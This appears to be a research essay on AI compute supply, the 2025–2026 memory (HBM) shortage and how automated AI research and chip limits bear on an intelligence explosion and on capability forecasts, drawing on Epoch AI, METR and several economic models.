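yearly improvement = θ × A^φ × effort^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms so far, and θ is a constant. φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. λ is at most one, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. With chips fixed and AI doing the research, an explosion requires:

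| Elasticity | Condition | Result if φ = 0.3, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.7, no explosion |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.3, no explosion |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below one, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require φ, which measures how much past progress speeds up further progress, to exceed one. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

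*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on compute limits as mixed. Its authors include Davidson and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving those limits aside, they calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Software quality would take 4.5 months to double at first, and each further doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before.

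That result depends heavily on leaving compute out. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), giving compute a weight of two thirds, at an elasticity of one, cuts the returns to research labour to about a third. With Chan and colleagues' other numbers unchanged, each doubling would then take about 46 per cent longer than the one before.

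Chan and colleagues list four ways in which research could get round a compute limit:

- better predictions from small experiments
- software that makes experiments cheaper
- kinds of AI that need less compute
- improvements that need no experiments at all

Better prediction raises x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If a laboratory can learn enough from tests at a 125th of full size instead of a hundredth, it can lose 20 per cent of its research compute and still run as many useful tests. Better researchers can therefore help even at an elasticity of zero, when adding more researchers would not. Some evidence suggests that AI could supply the judgement needed. In a comparison by Anthropic in April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its models from 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing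 its own product, and choosing a good next step is easier than predicting how a trillion-parameter model will behave.

More efficient software could also ease a shortage of experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, so neither runs short. In an online discussion of his paper, Whitfill accepted that the elasticity would then matter less, provided that both kinds of efficiency improve fast enough. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, experiments can still limit the pace of research.

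More efficient algorithms also do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. A better algorithm lets the laboratory repeat last year's experiments with half the compute, but the laboratory will also use it in its next large model. If it trains that model with as much compute as before, a test close to the model's size also needs as much compute as before. Efficiency therefore helps only to the extent that researchers can learn what they need from tests that do not grow in step with the largest model.

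The third way to cope with fewer experiments, changing the direction of research, is hard to assess from past data. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large models most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests this may be because companies expected their compute to keep growing and looked for ideas that would use it. In a lasting shortage, they might look for ideas that get more out of small training runs, as many university groups already do.

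Some improvements need hardly any experiments. For example, researchers can check on a few chips whether a faster program gives the same answers as the old one. But these speedups are limited, because a program that already runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

The opposing argument is that a laboratory eventually has to test its ideas at scale, however good its researchers are. Suppose it wants to make ten changes to its next model, and its researchers are 90 per cent sure that each is safe. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten are safe is about 35 per cent, so few companies would start an expensive training run without a large test. If the researchers were justifiably 99 per cent sure of each change, the chance would be about 90 per cent. But they would probably need a record of past large tests to become that reliable, and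 changes that work separately can still interfere with one another.

The elasticity therefore probably varies by type of research. It is probably well above zero for choosing training data, where small tests work fairly well, and close to zero for the final checks on a complete recipe.

### The chips that AI researchers use

AI systems that do research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a day of expert research takes about 500,000. If AI capable of expert research needed no more computing power per token than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

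One per cent of that capacity would be enough to run 200,000 automated researchers, so AI labour may need few chips. Experiments would then become the scarce input. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, roughly half of them for R&D. That half comes to about 435 for each of 2,000 human researchers, but only about four for each of 200,000 automated ones.

Suppose a laboratory moves 10 per cent of its research compute from experiments to agents that double its research labour. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, research effort rises by 34 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of one and by 30 per cent at 0.7. At zero, it falls by 10 per cent, because extra labour cannot make up for the lost experiments.

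In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 per cent, since it cannot have ended above 100. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth giving up the experiments it could have run with that compute. This is mild evidence that the elasticity is above zero for some of its work.

Productivity gains from AI so far do not seem large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9 per cent a point, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high,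 according to the paper. If labour has only half the weight in research and the elasticity of substitution is one, quadrupling labour doubles research effort, a gain of about 4 per cent a point. However, the gain per point is probably rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the gain from the latest models.

More spending on agents also brings diminishing returns. The same paper describes a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. The result for the agents comes from a single run, and newer agents may get further.

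In Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress accelerates only if AI learns new research tasks fast enough and the number of chips needed to run it also falls fast enough. If AI only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. Suppose it has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to 300 more. With Tadepalli's central elasticity between tasks, 0.61, it gets the output of 315 researchers when AI can do half of the tasks and 400 when AI can do three quarters. Learning more tasks after that adds nothing, because the laboratory has no more human or AI researchers to assign to them.

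Tadepalli tried 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. In 80 per cent of the combinations, the cost of running AI was the tighter limit. He leaves experimental compute out of the model, so his results do not show whether a laboratory would have enough chips to test its AI researchers' ideas.

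Automation may therefore ease a laboratory's labour shortage while making it more vulnerable to a chip shortage. If the laboratory in the example loses 20 per cent of its chips, its AI workforce shrinks from 300 to 240, and its total research labour falls by at most 15 per cent. With equal weights and an elasticity of one, a 15 per cent loss of labour and a 20 per cent loss of research compute together reduce research effort by 18 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if all the researchers were human. If AI did all the research, labour, compute and research effort would all fall by 20 per cent, whatever the elasticity. The exception is again the version based on near-frontier experiments, in which a laboratory can run as many experiments as before by training a smaller model.

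## What the shortage has done to AI progress and could do to forecasts

As of late 2026, the best models had improved about as fast during the memory shortage as before it. A laboratory that loses research compute should improve its models more slowly than it otherwise would, and if the leading laboratories had lost a lot of compute, measurements of the best models would probably show it. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed.

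### Compute and capabilities since 2024

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. In October it estimated a lower rate, with the capacity that companies add each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 and doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

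The January estimate covers all chips sold since 2022, including the surge of 2023, while the October estimate covers only new chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so the total may already be growing at close to that rate.

The memory shortage cannot explain the drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth, because packaging was still the main limit on chip output until early 2025. There are some signs that growth slowed further after HBM became the limit, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Google's supply grew especially fast. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent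 of 2 million H100s, more than Google DeepMind's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capabilities by combining scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI designed it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year.

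| Date | Leading model | Score | Main limit on chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | Packaging |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | HBM |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | HBM |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | HBM |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | HBM |

The best score rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025. It then rose by another 11 in about nine months, a rate of almost 15 a year. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page about an older Google model, lists a best score of 173 without naming the model behind it, so the best score has probably risen again since September.

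The biggest change in the trend came before the memory shortage. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete also show an acceleration, of 40 per cent, that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress sped up while growth in computing capacity slowed, so chip supply is evidently a poor guide to how fast AI improves over a year or two.

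### Why a steady trend does not settle the matter

A shortage of HBM takes more than a year to affect released models. Factories package a chip about two months before it ships, and Epoch AI allows several more months before a laboratory can use it. If installation takes three to six months, experiments take six, and the final training run takes three to five, a shortage in February 2025 would affect models released between about April and September 2026. The 2026 shortage would mostly affect models released in 2027 or later.

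The leading laboratories also avoided much of the shortage by outbidding other buyers. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their computing power about fourfold that year, as OpenAI had done the year before. Epoch AI also reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The trend in the index depends only on the world's best models, so a shortage that mainly affects smaller laboratories would hardly change it.

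Better algorithms can hide a slowdown in hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving at that rate while hardware growth falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, will grow 6.4-fold a year instead of 8.4-fold. If each doubling of compute brings a similar gain, progress is proportional to the logarithm of that growth, so it would slow by 13 per cent, or about 2 points a year on the capabilities index.

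A loss of 2 points a year would be hard to detect. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5's score alone runs from 159 to 166. A trend fitted to many models is more precise than a single score, but it still doesn't show how fast the index would have risen with more chips. The observed rise of 14 points a year might have been 16 without the shortage.

Software and faster memory have also helped with the work that depends most on memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning with agents is similar work, so laboratories could probably run more of these experiments than one would expect from the number of new chips.

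A slowdown in the index would not be clear evidence of a memory shortage either. Some laboratories paused part of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026 for safety reasons, which could delay their next models even if they have plenty of chips.

### China as a partial test

Chinese laboratories have had more trouble getting chips than American laboratories have, so their progress gives some indication of how a severe shortage affects AI research. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. Chinese companies stocked up beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks that month.

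At eight stacks per chip, 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 AI chips. Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, made only about 112,500 AI chips a quarter for most of 2024, according to rough estimates by Epoch AI. At that pace, the stacks from this one month would have supplied Huawei for almost two years, or less if it increased production or other companies took a large share.

Chinese companies could also buy HBM inside finished chips. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 274,000 H20 chips, a less powerful model designed for the Chinese market. Sales of Nvidia's China-specific chips were legal until about April 2025, and Epoch AI expected sales of the more powerful H200 to begin in 2026.

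Smuggling probably added to China's chip supply. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Making HBM in China is harder because the memory maker CXMT is limited in what equipment it can buy. Because China has these other sources, the HBM controls may not fully affect its research until 2027 or later.

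The table compares the best Chinese models with the first American models to score at least as high, using scores and release dates from Epoch AI.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 |
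| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 |

The lag grew during 2025 and then shrank. A steadily worsening chip shortage should have kept it growing. But many of the scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, which is roughly two months of progress, so the changes from one model to the next mean little.

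Separate comparisons of open models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, give similar results. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

These lags are much shorter than the difference in compute would lead one to expect. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai reportedly did in the year to June 2025. If a model's quality depended only on its developer's own R&D compute, and OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, Z.ai would have been more than two years behind. Yet Z.ai's GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, scored only slightly lower than o1, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

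Z.ai's figure omits the hardware it owns, but that hardware is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Denain and Wu suggest a better explanation, that a follower can copy what has worked. It can read published research, study open models and train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distilling Claude.

The Chinese results suggest that a laboratory with few chips can stay within months of the leaders. They are weak evidence of how a shortage would affect the leading laboratories, which have far less to copy. If the leaders slowed because they could not test enough ideas, their followers would probably slow too, and the lag would not change.

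### What slower growth does to dates

Many forecasts assume that AI will reach some level of ability once laboratories have a certain amount of compute. Slower growth delays that date:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required increase)

A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to 10 times the compute | Time to 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 23 months | 47 months |
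| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 40 months | 80 months |

Measured from January 2026, growth reaches tenfold in December 2027 if the doubling time is seven months, in June 2028 if it is nine and in April 2029 if it is twelve. The slowest case reaches tenfold growth about 17 months after the fastest and hundredfold growth about 33 months after it, so a lasting slowdown delays distant milestones much more than near ones.

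A temporary shortage delays all later milestones by a fixed amount instead of a growing one. Suppose compute doubles every twelve months for two years and then returns to doubling every seven. After those two years it has grown fourfold instead of almost elevenfold. The difference equals ten months of growth at the faster rate, so every later milestone arrives ten months late. If compute doubled every nine months during the shortage, the delay would be about five months.

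Even these delays could shrink if new memory factories led to unusually fast growth afterwards. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how severe the shortage is and how long it will last. Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027, and some memory makers expect shortages to last longer.

### From compute to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect what AI can do. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months.

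Their model has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is again the quality of the algorithms, and F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's formula for the improvement of algorithms, with compute for experiments (E) in place of research effort and 1 − β in place of φ. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If β is above zero, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. In the long run:

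growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments each get a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

When compute takes twice as long to double, so does the horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon needs 5.4 doublings to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That takes 38 months if each doubling takes seven months and 75 months if each takes fourteen.

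The model predicts that, if algorithms stay fixed, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use much the same training methods.

A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups of results, or 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. However, the horizon grew somewhat more slowly at the top of the range, and most horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

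The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability, at seven years, because that horizon is shorter today and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

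The forecast treats compute as the only input to research, so it leaves out any acceleration from automated researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour. The simple rule still holds if hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible when a company is short of money. But a company facing a chip shortage may still have the money to hire.

Suppose algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, and labour has a weight of one third in research. If labour and compute had been growing at the same rate and compute growth alone then halves, the horizon grows 42 per cent more slowly, rather than 50 per cent.

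OpenAI's growth so far is consistent with the projected compute path, because the projected slowdown has not yet begun. The company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, cited by Epoch AI. OpenAI also expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year before that.

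The link between compute and the horizon looks weaker. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, but the share used for R&D fell from 74 per cent to about half, so its R&D compute grew perhaps 2.7-fold, compared with a historical rate of about 3.3-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, horizon growth should then have been about 17 per cent slower than before. Instead, METR's trend had sped up by 40 per cent in late 2024.

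One year is too short to test a long-run rule well, especially because compute takes time to affect models, and the acceleration may have been a one-off gain from reasoning models. But another gain of that size could offset much of the forecast delay.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over much of AI research by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much hardware the scenario would need and how much the industry could make.

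Dean expected HBM and packaging to limit the growth of chip production to about 1.65-fold a year. He expected HBM production capacity to roughly double every year, but divided this growth by 1.2 because taller stacks are harder to make, and he made the same adjustment for packaging. He also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year. Together, these rates would increase total computing power about 2.25-fold a year.

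| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100 equivalents | 15 to 20 million |
| Yearly growth in the compute of new chips | 2.2- to 2.4-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Compute of the leading company, end of 2025 | about 1.25 million H100 equivalents | 1.74 million at OpenAI |
| AI's share of advanced logic in 2027 | at most about 40% | 86% of 3-nanometre output |

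Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the lower figure for world compute, "more than 15 million"; a later estimate was about 20 million. The leading company's 1.25 million comes from Dean's figures of 500,000 in spring 2025 and growth of 3.4-fold a year. The two figures for logic aren't strictly comparable, because Dean's also covers the 5-nanometre generation and the 86 per cent is a forecast by SemiAnalysis.

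So far, supply has grown slightly faster than Dean expected, even though memory ran short. A shortage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that chip production is below forecast, because demand may have grown even faster.

Dean was too optimistic about the supply of logic wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was fully booked by early 2026, though he had thought wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production before 2028. He expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips still became 1.35 times as efficient each year, the total computing power of each year's new chips would grow only about 1.7-fold a year and take more than four years to increase tenfold. The early shortage suggests this slowdown could come sooner than he expected.

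In the forecast, experiments use much more compute than the AI systems that design them. By the end of 2027, the leading company has up to 20 million H100 equivalents and uses about 35 per cent of them, or 7 million, for experiments. It needs 6 per cent, or 1.2 million, to run about a million AI researchers at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean describes this division as much more speculative than his supply forecast, because it depends on the rapid progress assumed in the scenario.

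A shortfall in chips would therefore mostly reduce the compute available for experiments. If the company had 20 per cent less compute, leaving it with 16 million H100 equivalents, and protected every other use, experiments would get 3 million instead of 7 million. If it cut every use equally, they would get 5.6 million, still several times as much as OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

### Whether supply will keep up

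*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, examined the potential bottlenecks to scaling AI and found that each could probably be overcome by 2030. That finding is compatible with a memory shortage, because memory makers can respond to high prices by building factories. However, the report extrapolated existing trends in compute, power and data, so its forecasts would not account for a limit that has not yet affected those trends.

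Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that AI grew quickly partly because it could use resources that already existed. Chip factories could switch from other products to AI chips, and vast amounts of training text were available. The article predicts that some of these advantages will run out, and the opportunity to take factory capacity from other industries was already shrinking in 2026. It also claims that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since early 2022, which is well above what Epoch AI's growth rate implies, but its argument does not depend on that figure.

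*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* names power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. These could slow progress even if memory makers ended the shortage, and all three would probably last longer than a lack of factory space.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) expects AI companies to run short of capacity to serve users. It estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model if each request contained 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, as in some work by agents, the figure falls to 500 million. Estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so the highest already exceeds the lower supply figure. Demand grows roughly tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply by about 2030 even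 if the lowest estimate of demand and the highest estimate of supply are correct.

The range is wide, and demand is unlikely to grow tenfold every year until 2030. Higher prices would push many users towards smaller models, which are improving quickly. But they would also make it more expensive for a laboratory to keep chips for research, because it could earn more by using them to serve customers. Research could then lose compute even if the world's supply of chips kept doubling every nine months.
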